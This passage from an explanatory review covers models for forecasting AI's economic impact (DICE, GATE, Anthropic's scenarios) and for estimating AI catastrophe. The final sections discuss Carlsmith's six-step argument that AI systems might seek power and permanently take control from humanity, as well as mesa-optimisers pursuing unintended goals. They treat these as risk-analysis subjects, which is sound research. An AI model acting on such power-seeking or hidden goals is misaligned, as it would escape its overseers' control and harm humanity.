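The first term in the decomposition measures how much the outcome depends on the scenario, not how much people disagree about AI progress. If A and B both gave rapid progress a 25% chance, they would agree about AI progress, but the scenario would still account for 85% of the variance because both would be uncertain about it. In the real data, the figure of less than 4% therefore includes shared uncertainty as well as disagreement. The part due to disagreement should be smaller still, which supports Karger and colleagues against Cunningham.

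The scenarios describe AI only up to 2030, but the forecasts go up to 2050. Suppose two people both assume rapid progress by 2030 and believe that participation falls by one point for every 3% of today's work that AI takes over. One expects AI to stall after 2030 and take over 15% of the work by 2050, while the other expects it to keep improving and take over 45%. Their forecasts for participation will differ by ten points. The decomposition would treat this whole difference as disagreement about economic effects, even though the two people have identical views about economics.

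This could matter a lot in practice, because experts are least sure about what AI will be able to do after 2030. In the panel's eighth survey, the median expert's interquartile range for AGI, assuming it arrives this century, was 2039 to 2065. Economists gave a combined 86% chance to the slow and moderate scenarios, which are compatible with AGI arriving in 2035 or not arriving by 2050.

Even for 2030, people who choose the same scenario can disagree about the technology. Combining slow and moderate progress, as in the example, puts people who expect one in the same scenario as people who expect the other. The scenarios at either end also have no outer limit. Someone who expects AI barely good enough to count as rapid has to choose the same scenario as someone who expects superintelligence. A commenter on titotal's post thought even the panel's slow scenario was far too optimistic, because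 its robots could make coffee and load dishwashers by 2030, but someone with that view would still have to choose "slow".

Forecasts for 2030 are a better test, since they leave no time for AI to improve after the date the scenarios describe. When the panel answered a version of the economic questions, computer scientists expected growth of 5% in 2030 under rapid progress, while economists expected 3%. This supports Karger and colleagues, since the two professions had made similar forecasts about AI itself but expected different economic results from the same capabilities. Some of the gap could still exist because they pictured the scenario differently. A computer scientist might imagine AI reaching that level in 2028, leaving businesses two years to adopt it, while an economist might imagine it arriving in December 2030.

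The analysis also depends on each person's answers being consistent. In the worked example, Karger and colleagues calculate the slow-or-moderate forecast from the other answers, which can give absurd results. Someone who gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects 8% growth if it happens, but only 2% growth overall, has implied that the economy will otherwise shrink by 2% a year. The researchers dropped incoherent forecasts from the main analysis. This is sensible, but the people who remain are probably more used to thinking in probabilities than the typical economist or engineer.

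Even if everyone learned in 2030 which scenario had come about, most of the disagreement about participation in 2050 would probably remain. Similarly, the 2023 project found that events before 2030 explained little of the disagreement about extinction. This doesn't show that economics is the main thing experts disagree about. To test that, researchers would have to ask experts to forecast participation in 2050 assuming a given level of AI in that year, and see how much the forecasts still differed.

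### Who has been closest so far

Some forecasts of AI's capabilities can already be scored, unlike the economic forecasts, and they have mostly been too low. In late 2025, the panel's median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of the problems in a very hard programming test in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that a model reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems at the time, so luck may have played a part.

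The results in mathematics are harder to attribute to luck. In 2025, the median expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030 on FrontierMath, a set of problems that might each take a doctoral student several days. Todd reports that models reached 94% by September 2026.

Todd scored several groups' forecasts of AI progress over the 18 months to October 2026. Company leaders came closest and were the only group that was mostly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they predicted would happen in six months took between six and 18. AI experts came next, ahead of superforecasters and the general public. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annual revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the figure was $100 billion by July. Todd also did badly on the FrontierMath benchmark, having predicted a score of 32% for the end of 2026.

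This ranking reflects poorly on the panel, whose median expert had expected much slower progress than the company leaders did. But forecasters haven't always underestimated progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts in one survey were mostly close. The largest miss was on a cybersecurity test, where AI did 20 percentage points better than expected. On the mathematics test FrontierMath, the median forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. That score then jumped to 94% in 2026, overtaking many forecasts.

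Todd's ranking of the groups also runs from most to least optimistic. When almost everything arrives early, the most optimistic group will look best whether or not it understands more than the others. Company leaders have an advantage because they see models before anyone else, but they also have products to sell. Only a period of slower progress would show whether they can predict slowdowns as accurately as booms.

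These scores are of little use for judging economists. Todd's main groups don't include them, and the panel's early surveys found no clear difference between economists and computer scientists on AI progress. They disagree about what happens to the economy afterwards. Economists expect growth to stay within its historical range even when machines outperform people at most work, whereas some models that derive growth from automation predict an unprecedented acceleration. The first good test will come in 2030, if AI progress is rapid enough for the forecasts of 3% and 5% growth to apply.

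## GATE and its model in climate economics

When an economist and a computer scientist forecast different growth rates under rapid AI progress, a survey records the two numbers but not the steps behind them. People who build a linked model have to write those steps down, and the model shows how an assumption about computer chips can change a figure for economic growth. Climate economists have built such models, called integrated assessment models, for more than thirty years and have learned a good deal about which disagreements the models can settle.

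### The loop in DICE

The economist William Nordhaus developed the best-known one, DICE (the Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy), in the early 1990s, and shared the 2018 Nobel prize in economics for this line of work. DICE goes round in a loop:

1. Capital, labour and technology produce the world's output, which causes carbon dioxide emissions. Governments can cut emissions at a cost.
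2. Oceans and land absorb some of the carbon dioxide, and the rest stays in the atmosphere.
3. The gas in the atmosphere warms the planet. In the 2016 version, doubling its concentration eventually causes about 3.1°C of warming.
4. Warming destroys part of the world's output. People consume or invest what is left, and the investment helps to produce the next period's output and emissions.

Climate scientists supply the second and third steps, and economists supply the other two. The damage function connects the two fields' work by converting a temperature into a loss of output. In the 2016 version, the share lost is 0.00236 × T², where T is warming in degrees Celsius. That gives 2.1% of output at 3°C and 8.5% at 6°C. DICE then searches for the path of emissions cuts that gives people the highest total welfare over several centuries.

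### Stern, Nordhaus and the discount rate

In 2006 the economist Nicholas Stern published a review for the British government that called for deep and immediate cuts in emissions. Nordhaus had long recommended modest cuts at first and larger ones later. Most of the difference came from how much they thought future losses should count today, rather than from disagreement about the climate.

Economists usually calculate the discount rate r with a formula named after Frank Ramsey:

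r = ρ + η × g

Here ρ is how much less a person's welfare counts for each year it lies in the future, g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and η measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. Stern and Nordhaus chose these values:

| | Stern | Nordhaus |
|---|---|---|
| ρ | 0.1% | 1.5% |
| η | 1 | 2 |
| g | 1.3% | 2% |
| Discount rate r | 1.4% | 5.5% |
| Value today of $1 trillion of damage in 100 years | $249 billion | $4.7 billion |

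The last row follows from the discount rates. Stern would spend over fifty times as much as Nordhaus to prevent the same loss a century from now. Stern's team had used a different climate model, but Nordhaus put Stern's values into DICE and left everything else unchanged. This raised the best carbon price for 2015 from about $35 to about $360 per ton of carbon.

This didn't bring the two closer to agreement. Nordhaus thought that the discount rate should match the returns people demand on their investments, and that Stern's values implied people should save far more than they do. Stern replied that markets show how people trade off their own present and future, not what they owe to people who haven't been born. He thought the only good reason to give future welfare less weight is that humanity might go extinct, and his rate of 0.1% a year amounts to about a 10% chance of extinction per century.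 No climate model can settle how to choose the discount rate, but DICE did show that this was the question they needed to argue about.

### Pindyck's objection

In 2013 Robert Pindyck, an economist at MIT, argued that the damage functions had no real basis in theory or data. Nobody has observed an economy in a world 6°C warmer than before industrialisation, so the 8.5% in DICE comes from extending a simple curve far beyond the evidence. Pindyck concluded that the models were no use for understanding a climate catastrophe, which he considered the most important issue for policy, and that their precise results made people think economists knew more than they did.

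Defenders of the models replied that any government that sets a carbon price is assuming some level of damage, and that others can at least check an equation and replace it. Researchers have since estimated parts of the damage function from data on harvests and on deaths in hot weather. The defenders' reply is good for moderate warming but much weaker for extreme warming, because no one can measure that damage yet. Pindyck later proposed asking economists and climate scientists directly how likely very large losses are, but that brings back the problems of expert surveys.

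### From dollars to effective compute

Predictions about AI and growth differ even more than Stern's and Nordhaus's carbon prices. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, contrast the economist Daron Acemoglu's view that AI will add less than 2% to US output over ten years with claims that it could raise world economic growth above 30% a year. In March 2025 the research group Epoch AI released a model meant to put both views into one framework. Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues (2025), in *GATE*, describe the model as a loop in which investment buys computing power, computing power automates tasks, automation raises output, and output pays for more investment.

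The first module comes from computer science and the economics of innovation. Its central quantity is effective compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations that the world's AI chips can perform, adjusted for better algorithms. If a new training method gets the same result from half as many operations, the same chips supply twice as much effective compute. Erdil and colleagues cite estimates that algorithmic progress halves the operations required every 9 to 16 months. In symbols:

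C = Q × S

C is effective compute, Q is the number of operations per year that existing chips can perform, and S is software efficiency, which starts at 1 in 2025. The stock of chips changes as follows:

change in Q per year = I × H − 0.3 × Q

I is spending on new chips, H is the number of operations per year that a dollar buys, and 30% of the stock wears out or becomes obsolete each year. H starts at about 10¹⁸, based on Nvidia's H100 chip. Both H and S improve through research. For hardware:

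growth rate of H = θ × H^(−φ) × R^λ

R is spending on research, and θ sets the overall pace. The exponent λ is only 0.14, so doubling research spending speeds up progress by about 10%. The positive φ means that improvements get harder to find as hardware gets better. Software follows an equation of the same form, but better software improves every chip already in use, while better hardware improves only new ones.

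More spending can't expand the supply of chips quickly, because factories and specialised machines take years to build. In GATE, chips cost 3.75 times their normal price when bought at a yearly rate equal to half the existing stock, and ten times their normal price when the rate equals the whole stock.

### From compute to automated tasks

The second module combines AI researchers' work on scaling, which relates computing power to performance, with a way of describing jobs that comes from labour economics. Erdil and colleagues place all the tasks in the economy on a line from the easiest to automate to the hardest. The share f that AI can do depends on its capability, measured in effective compute:

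f = 10% + 90% × (log C* − log C_low) / (log C_full − log C_low)

Capability C* is the effective compute used in the largest training run, multiplied by up to about 316 to account for the finished system working longer on each problem. The automated share stays at its initial 10% until capability reaches C_low, then rises to 100% at C_full and stays there.

The largest training run at the start of 2025 used about 5 × 10²⁵ operations. With the default values, multiplying this by 316 gives 1.6 × 10²⁸, which is below the C_low of roughly 10³⁰·⁶, so AI can do 10% of tasks. Above C_low, each tenfold increase in capability adds about 15 percentage points. AI can do 30% of tasks once the largest training run is about 5,000 times its 2025 size, and all tasks once it is 200 million times that size. Better algorithms supply part of the increase.

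The world's remaining computing power runs "digital workers". The number of them on a task is the computing power assigned to it divided by the amount needed to match one person. For a task 30% of the way along the line, a single H100 could do the work of about 60,000 people if the AI system had enough training. If its training fell short by a factor of 316, the most that extra running time can make up for, replacing one person would take more than one H100. It can therefore be worth spending heavily on training even after AI can do a task.

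GATE's automation function comes from a 2023 model by Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy. Davidson's median estimate of the time between AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could do all of them was about three years. In his model, investment mostly grew at rates the user chose, whereas GATE calculates how much it would be worth investing.

### From tasks to output, and back to investment

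The third module is a standard growth model from macroeconomics:

Y = A × W^0.65 × K^0.35

Y is output, K is ordinary capital such as buildings and machines, A is a fixed level of technology, and W is the total amount of work done by people and AI. To get W, GATE combines the work done on every task in a way that gives most weight to whatever is scarcest. If x is the amount of work done on a task:

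W = (average of x^(−0.65) over all tasks)^(−1/0.65)

(The 0.65 in this formula is unrelated to the 0.65 in the previous one.) A million digital accountants add little if there are still too few nurses. Economists call this kind of bottleneck a Baumol effect, and sceptics often cite it as a reason to expect AI to increase growth only modestly.

The formula shows how strong the bottleneck is. Suppose AI goes from doing 10% of tasks to 30%, and digital workers are so cheap that those tasks no longer limit output. If the people AI displaces spread out evenly over the remaining tasks, W rises by a factor of (0.9/0.7)^2.54, or 1.89. With the same buildings and machines, output then rises by 51% (1.89^0.65 ≈ 1.51). If the displaced people stop working instead, output rises by 29%. Over two years, that is growth of 23% or 13% a year. The remaining 70% of tasks hold the economy back, but much less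 than one might expect.

Each year in GATE, an imaginary social planner divides output between consumption, ordinary capital, chips, hardware research and software research, and divides computing power between training and running AI. As in DICE, the planner chooses the plan that gives the average household the highest welfare over time, so the discount rate matters here too. GATE discounts future welfare by 5% a year, compared with 1.5% for Nordhaus and 0.1% for Stern. Erdil and colleagues took the 5% from studies of how governments discount future consumption. In Ramsey's formula, a discount rate for consumption already includes an allowance for people getting richer, and GATE then adds that allowance again. The 5% may therefore be higher than they intended, and a lower rate would lead the planner to invest even more in AI.

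### Results with and without added frictions

Epoch AI's announcement of the model, *GATE* (2025), reports that growth during automation is between 2 and 20 times its recent average of about 3% a year. With the model's default settings, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027, according to Potlogea and Ho. Growth can exceed 20% when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, and passes 30% when AI has automated between 50% and 70% of them.

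Potlogea and Ho consider the figure for 2027 extremely unlikely. To see what might bring it down, they added three frictions:

- Companies capture only part of the benefit of their research, so they do less of it.
- Investors think there is an even chance that AI will never get beyond 30% of tasks.
- Nobody whose task AI takes over ever moves to another one.

With all three assumptions, growth was 12% a year when AI had automated 40% of tasks, about as fast as the East Asian economies grew in their best years of the 20th century. Growth still passed 30% around full automation. The third assumption is much harsher than reality, since some displaced workers would find other work. The result is therefore reasonable evidence that high growth in GATE doesn't depend on workers changing jobs easily.

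The investment figures are harder to defend. The default planner would have spent $25 trillion on AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output, whereas the largest AI companies spent about $200 billion in 2024. Adding the first two frictions still leaves the planner's initial spending at about 15% of world output, down from 24%.

Potlogea and Ho admit that they can't fully explain the gap. They suggest future regulation, taxes on AI profits, the cost of robots and human conformism as possible reasons. They conclude that the world is probably investing too little in AI, although they would weigh that against the harm it could do. But they concede that the model may have left out something investors can see, and this is probably the case if it is wrong about the present by a factor of more than a hundred. If so, the same omission could also be inflating the growth forecasts.

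### How well each field's part holds up

GATE's automation function plays much the same role as the damage function in DICE. It connects the two disciplines, most of the results depend on it, and nobody has observed the part of the curve that matters. The figure for full automation, 10³⁶·⁵ operations, comes from a 2020 report that compared AI training with the human brain and with evolution. Users can set it anywhere from 10³³ to 10⁴¹. In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, a podcast episode about the model, the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin complained that no setting seemed to produce a future without a takeoff. When Benzell entered the most pessimistic values the website accepted, the model still projected that the world economy would grow by 10% in 2030.

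AI researchers could also object to the part of the model that draws on their field. Effective compute treats all algorithmic progress as a reduction in the compute needed for existing abilities, although some discoveries make new abilities possible. The model also leaves out the supply of training data. Erdil and colleagues acknowledge both problems, and cite research suggesting that delays in moving data between chips could limit training runs beyond about 10²⁸ to 10³¹ operations. Full automation would take a training run of around 10³⁴ effective operations. Even if software became 10,000 times as efficient, which is the default ceiling, that run would require 10³⁰ actual operations, which is within that range.

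Economists have focused on the bottlenecks. Benzell and Fradkin put the chance of growth above 20% in 2027 at about one in a thousand, because nearly every sector would have to expand at once, including housing, mining and medical trials. GATE uses a single number for how easily any task can replace any other, so in the model trimming hedges can replace driving a bus as easily as washing hair can replace cutting it. Benzell argues that most pairs of tasks may be easy to substitute, but a few that aren't can hold up everything else. A single average will therefore understate the bottleneck.

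GATE also leaves out robots. Digital workers can do physical tasks as soon as AI is capable enough, without anyone having to build machines for them. Benzell and Fradkin compared this with electric cars, which have still not replaced the existing fleet years after they became practical. This omission makes growth in the model too fast, but others make it too slow. For example, AI in GATE never invents anything outside computing, so even a large number of digital scientists would produce no new medicines or materials. Some AI researchers told Epoch AI that the model was far too conservative for reasons like this.

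GATE also leaves out the self-improving AI that *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* disagree about. In GATE, research progress depends on spending, and AI can't replace the researchers. Potlogea and Ho note that software could improve explosively in the model only if the whole economy grew at absurd rates, such as 1,000% a year. GATE therefore can't support an argument for or against a software explosion inside a single company.

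In its documentation, Epoch AI advises users to treat the results as conditional forecasts, not as its own predictions, and to trust the general patterns more than the numbers. It also warns that the program sometimes fails to find the best plan, and suggests changing a setting slightly to see whether a surprising result persists. The model is least useful around full automation. Growth in the model eventually levels off, but Erdil and colleagues say further work would have to test whether this would still happen if AI could invent new technology. Benzell found that the figures for output after full automation were meaningless.

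Benzell and Fradkin had complaints about GATE, but they thought it connected technologists and economists better than anything before it. They could say which equation they objected to and what should replace it. Pindyck's critics defended DICE in the same way, arguing that explicit guesses are easier to correct than hidden ones. The argument applies to GATE too, but in both cases a guess can be corrected only once someone has better evidence.

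### No rivals, accidents or governments

GATE has no strategic actors. A single planner runs the world economy, so no company rushes a release to beat a competitor and no country restricts another's access to chips. Benzell and Fradkin pointed out that competing laboratories would each train much the same system, wasting computing power on work the planner would do only once. Benzell suggested dividing the training figures by five, for five leading laboratories, but accepted that this might delay the results by only a year because computing power grows so fast.

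GATE also contains no accidents. DICE was built because economic growth has a harmful side effect that in turn reduces output. GATE has a similar feedback loop but leaves out the damages. Its only comparable feature is a limit on how much heat the world's computers can release, which is very far off. More AI is therefore almost always better, and the planner's main problem is how to get it sooner. The first of the three frictions has the same bias, since it assumes that companies do too little research because others share the benefits. Companies also don't bear all of the harm if their systems escape human control or help someone build a weapon, which would be a reason for them to do less research. Other researchers have modelled AI catastrophes, but separately from economic growth.

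GATE's users can impose a policy by capping the size of training runs, taxing chips or subsidising research. But nobody inside the model responds to events, so unemployment can't lead to a new law or a frightening incident to a pause. Benzell and Fradkin wanted settings for regulation, safety checks and public debt. Even with those settings, users would have to guess what governments will do. Political scientists might help with that part of the forecast, but none of GATE's modules comes from political science.

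### Anthropic's economic scenarios

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer model that avoids some of these problems by doing less. It was published in September 2026 for the Anthropic Institute, which belongs to the AI company Anthropic, and covers the US economy up to 2030. Charles Jones, who worked on it, also devised the theory of research behind GATE's equations for hardware and software. The new model has no planner and doesn't calculate how much the world will invest in AI. Users choose how capable AI becomes and how widely people adopt it, and the model calculates the effects on growth, wages and unemployment.

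Korinek and colleagues describe three scenarios, to which they attach no probabilities:

| By 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those on which people use it | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain on those tasks | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Output compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Growth per year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
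| Workers' share of income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

A short calculation roughly reproduces the model's productivity gain in the extreme scenario. People use AI on 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of tasks, the gain on those tasks is 0.8 in logarithms, and labour starts with 60% of income. Multiplying the three gives 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.6 ≈ 14%, close to the full model's 13.4%. Output rises by more than twice as much as productivity, mainly because higher returns attract 56% more capital.

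GATE's growth rate was above 20% with 30% of tasks automated under its default settings, and 12% with 40% automated when frictions were added. The extreme scenario's growth rate of 15.4%, with AI in use on 30% of tasks, is in the same range. The two models therefore produce fairly similar growth rates once AI does about a third of the work, but they differ much more on how soon that could happen. GATE has no delay between AI being able to do a task and people using it, while the newer model sets adoption separately, which is useful because surveys can measure adoption now. Both models' growth rates are several times higher than the rate that economists on the expert panel expected in 2030 after rapid AI progress.

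The newer model also estimates who gains and who loses, which GATE's planner does not need to know. In the extreme scenario, wages for office and professional work end up 11.5% lower than they would have been without AI, while wages in other occupations end up 33.6% higher. Total income from labour hardly changes, and nearly all of the extra output goes to owners of capital.

Some of these results depend on assumptions that have nothing to do with AI. In the extreme scenario, average wages are 9.2% below the path without AI if investors are slow to supply new capital, and 30.1% above it if they supply as much as anyone wants at the usual return. Two economists who agree completely about the technology could therefore disagree about whether it makes the average worker richer. As with Stern and Nordhaus, the model shows which number they should be arguing about, in this case how strongly investors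 respond to higher returns. Economists can measure that, so this disagreement is easier to resolve than one about the value of future people's welfare.

Korinek and colleagues also used the model to turn ordinary people's opinions into economic forecasts. They asked 10,980 American adults questions such as which of eight tasks AI would be able to do by 2030 and how long a displaced worker would need to find a new kind of job. They ran the model for each of the 3,259 people who answered every question. In the median forecast, output was 8.6% higher than without AI, close to the substantial scenario, and the middle half of the forecasts ranged from 3% to 19%. This method avoids asking people with no training in economics to forecast growth. But respondents chose only the inputs, so an error in the model would affect all 3,259 forecasts in the same way.

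Like GATE, the model leaves out catastrophes and politics, as Korinek and colleagues acknowledge. It also leaves out rapid progress in robotics, which is the main reason it stops in 2030. Its sponsor sells AI, but the three scenarios cover such a wide range that it is hard to see a bias towards any one of them.

AI speeds up research in this model, but this adds well under 1% to labour productivity by 2030, even in the extreme scenario, because research still depends on physical work that AI can't do. Korinek and colleagues call this a likely lower bound, and contrast it with another 2026 model, by Davidson, Basil Halperin, Tom Houlden and Korinek, in which automated research can make growth accelerate explosively. The results differ because of how much progress in research feeds back into further automation in each model, not simply because one team was more optimistic, since Korinek helped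 to build both.

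## Models that break AI catastrophe into steps

The economic models leave out the chance that AI causes a disaster. To estimate it, researchers often list the events that would have to happen first, and ask how likely each is if all the earlier ones have happened. The best-known example is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which Carlsmith wrote while working at Open Philanthropy. He estimated the chance that, by 2070, AI systems would seek power in ways nobody intended and permanently take control from humanity.

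The argument concerns systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research or military strategy. They also make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power would help those plans succeed. These are Carlsmith's six steps, with the field that seems best placed to judge each:

| By 2070 | Field | Probability | All steps so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems is possible and affordable | Computer science | 65% | 65% |
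| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | Economics | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | AI safety research | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | Safety engineering and regulation | 65% | 14% |
| 5. Nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | Political science and security studies | 40% | 5.4% |
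| 6. This loss is an existential catastrophe | Moral philosophy | 95% | 5.1% |

The division between fields is only approximate. Carlsmith's 40% for the third step reflects engineering judgments, but also an expectation that fear of lawsuits and regulation would make companies wary of systems they didn't trust. The sixth step depends on values, because Carlsmith defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to human civilisation. Someone who expected AI systems to create a good future without us could accept the first five steps and reject the last.

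Carlsmith called his figures unstable. Low and high guesses for each step gave overall estimates from 1% to 40%, and by May 2022 he had raised his own to more than 10%. Events can change one part of the calculation without affecting the rest. For example, someone might now consider the first two steps certain because AI is proving famous theorems and companies are racing to build agents. That would raise the original 5% to about 10%, even if their views on safety and politics stayed the same.

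### What the reviewers disagreed about

Open Philanthropy invited philosophers, AI researchers and forecasters to review the report and give their own probabilities. The overall estimates of twelve reviewers ranged from 0.00002%, from the philosopher David Thorstad, to at least 77%, from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI. In 2023 Good Judgment put the same questions to superforecasters. Their median answers appear here beside those of Carlsmith and two reviewers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Daniel Kokotajlo:

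| Step | Carlsmith | Aschenbrenner | Kokotajlo | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Possible to build | 65% | 25% | 77% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| 3. Safe versions much harder | 40% | 40% | 75% | 58% |
| 4. $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 65% | 90% | 25% |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 40% | 20% | 95% | 5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 50% | 98% | 40% |
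| Product of the six | 5.1% | 0.5% | 44% | 0.2% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 0.5% | 65% | 1% |

The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the technology. Their first three answers multiply to 42%, twice his 21%. But their last three multiply to 0.5%, and his multiply to 25%. As in the 2022 tournament, most of the disagreement was about what would happen once the technology existed, which comparing the overall estimates of 5% and 1% would not have revealed.

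Carlsmith changed his view only slightly in response. He didn't find the superforecasters' written arguments persuasive, and he thought skill at forecasting gave them little authority on the sixth step, which he considered largely a matter of ethics.

### How small disagreements multiply

Modest disagreements about each step can produce a large disagreement about the final forecast. Suppose one person gives each of six steps an 80% chance and another gives each 50%. Their estimates differ by a factor of only 1.6 at each step, but their final forecasts are 26% (0.8⁶) and 1.6% (0.5⁶), which differ by a factor of 17. At the end of the 2023 adversarial collaboration, the worried group's median forecast was about 170 times the sceptics'. A difference of a factor of about 2.3 at each of six steps would produce that gap.

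If specialists persuaded the two people to agree completely on one step, their forecasts would still differ by a factor of about ten. Bringing the forecasts close together therefore requires progress on most of the steps, with specialists from most of the fields.

The gap grows this much only because Kokotajlo was higher than Aschenbrenner on all six steps. If a coin toss had decided who was higher at each step, their final forecasts would typically differ by a factor of about three. A consistent difference like this can come from evidence that bears on several steps, such as a belief that AI will improve very quickly, but it can also come from a general mood about AI.

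### Turning a debate into a diagram

Carlsmith's chain has room for only one route to disaster. Clarke, Cottier, Englander and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project*, tried to map the whole debate. They started from a 2019 diagram of disputed questions by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah, then added to it from published arguments and conversations with experts. Each point in their diagram is a disputed claim or an uncertain quantity. An arrow from one to another means that learning about the first should change someone's estimate of the second. The diagram has several linked modules:

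- **Analogies and starting beliefs**, such as what human evolution suggests about how quickly intelligence can develop.
- **Routes to high-level machine intelligence**, including the hardware and other technologies it might need.
- **Progress after that point**, including self-improvement and sudden jumps in ability.
- **Learned optimisation**, or whether training will produce "mesa-optimisers", systems that search for ways to achieve a goal of their own, which may differ from the one their developers trained them for.
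- **Safety research**, and how it could change the answers elsewhere.
- **Ways to fail**, from a takeover by one AI system to a gradual loss of control.

Two people who disagree about the risk of a sudden takeover can work backwards through the model's arrows to find out why. Both might accept that an AI system could design a better successor but disagree about whether it would act enough like an agent to try, which is a narrower question. Or they might draw the arrows differently, in which case agreeing on every number would not settle the dispute.

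The project planned to fill the diagram with experts' probabilities and calculate the chance of each kind of failure. Its software could accept such numbers, but the team did not produce a validated estimate. *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks*, one of the project's posts, explains some of the obstacles. Researchers disagree about what a mesa-optimiser is, so they would be answering different questions if asked how likely one is to emerge. People who aren't already worried about mesa-optimisers may not understand the term well enough to answer, and leaving them out would bias the result. Different parts of the diagram also need different experts, such as machine-learning researchers, cognitive scientists or evolutionary biologists.

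The team therefore began with vocabulary, using an exercise in which people sort cards with AI safety terms into groups and explain their choices. They had tried it among themselves but not yet with outside experts, and they had no good way to summarise the results. They acknowledged that the diagram might be more valuable than any numbers they put into it.

A follow-up, *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, builds a smaller working model from Carlsmith's six steps and the reviewers' answers. It gives 9.15% as the reviewers' median, apparently by multiplying the medians for each step. The median of the twelve reviewers' own overall estimates is just under 3%. A reviewer who gives one step a very low probability ends up with a low overall estimate but barely affects the median for that step. Pooling before or after multiplying can therefore matter as much as the choice of pooling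 rule.

The follow-up also shows how easily such a model can mislead. When it replaces Carlsmith's six probabilities with increasingly wide ranges, the median result falls from 5% to about 0.75%, although being less certain about the steps doesn't make catastrophe less likely. The mean hardly changes, because a few very high results balance the many low ones, and it is the better figure to use when deciding how much to spend on prevention.

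### Do long chains make disaster look unlikely?

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives the right answer only if people estimate each one as if all the earlier steps had happened, which they find hard to imagine. Suppose the world is equally likely to be careless or careful about AI, and each of six steps has a 90% chance of happening in a careless world and a 10% chance in a careful one. Considered alone, each step has a 50% chance, and multiplying the six gives 1.6%. The correct answer is the average of 0.9⁶ and 0.1⁶, which is 27%. It is higher because if the first few steps happened, the world would probably be the careless one, and the remaining steps would then be likely too.

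Giving each step to a different field makes this mistake more likely. A political scientist who answers only the fifth question may not have considered what the first four steps would have revealed about governments.

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this kind of error the multiple-stage fallacy. In 2015, for example, the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by assuming he had an even chance of surviving each of six stages. Yudkowsky warns that people who refuse to give any step a very high probability can make anything look almost impossible, according to *Multiple stage fallacy* on Arbital, an online encyclopedia that covers AI safety.

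Carlsmith accepted the danger but pointed out that using fewer steps can hide conditions that must hold. A bias in one method doesn't show that another is better. He rewrote the argument with three steps, assigned them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is a weak check because he deliberately kept his answers consistent.

Kokotajlo's answers show the effect more clearly. They multiply to 44%, but he gave an overall estimate of 65% and was worried about the fallacy. The superforecasters' overall median (1%) was also higher than the product of their medians (0.2%), but that is poor evidence of a bias because multiplying medians can produce a gap by itself. Among the invited reviewers, the gap went the other way.

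The chain also omits some routes to disaster. Carlsmith acknowledges that someone might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive, and that less advanced systems might also seek power. He would add one or two percentage points for such cases. His estimate excludes disasters that people cause by misusing AI. Eli Lifland, another reviewer, gave the six steps a combined probability of 30% but put the chance of any existential catastrophe involving AI at 35–40%.

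In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares considers Carlsmith's 5% estimate much too low. Like the worried participants in 2023, he thinks humanity survives only if many things go right. If survival requires six things, each with an 80% chance, humanity has a 26% chance of surviving, but if catastrophe requires six things with the same probabilities, that chance is 74%. The arithmetic cannot show which outcome to break into steps. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* recommends building both kinds of model and comparing them in detail, which would at least make people explain why they consider one outcome the default.

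### Newer models of particular dangers

Recent work has concentrated on narrower threats for which more data exist. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) report on a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. They trace this step-by-step approach to a 1975 study of American nuclear reactors, which broke a major accident into smaller failures and estimated how likely each one was. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) mapped steps by which self-improving AI could cause a disaster.

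A method that Murray and colleagues proposed in 2025 estimates the damage, in dollars per year, from cyberattacks that use AI. It combines the number of attackers, how often each attacks, the chance of success at each stage and the cost of a successful attack. The starting figures come from past incidents, and experts estimate how much an AI system with a given benchmark score would change each one. The method connects computer science to criminal behaviour and economic losses.

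It is debatable whether so much detail helps. One critic suggested that cybersecurity experts who had seen what an AI system could do should estimate the annual damage directly instead. Jakub Kryś, who works on these models, replied that experts in his workshops preferred narrower questions. Their preference is a good reason to expect better answers to each question, but a model still has to combine those answers correctly.

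Jackson and colleagues found that most current models treat their inputs as independent, with little justification. But an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at evading detection. Modelling such connections quickly becomes difficult as inputs are added, because five inputs form 10 pairs and ten form 45. Most models also describe a fixed attack on a fixed defence, although attackers and defenders adapt to each other. Because any list of scenarios is incomplete, the totals may be closer to a minimum than a best estimate.

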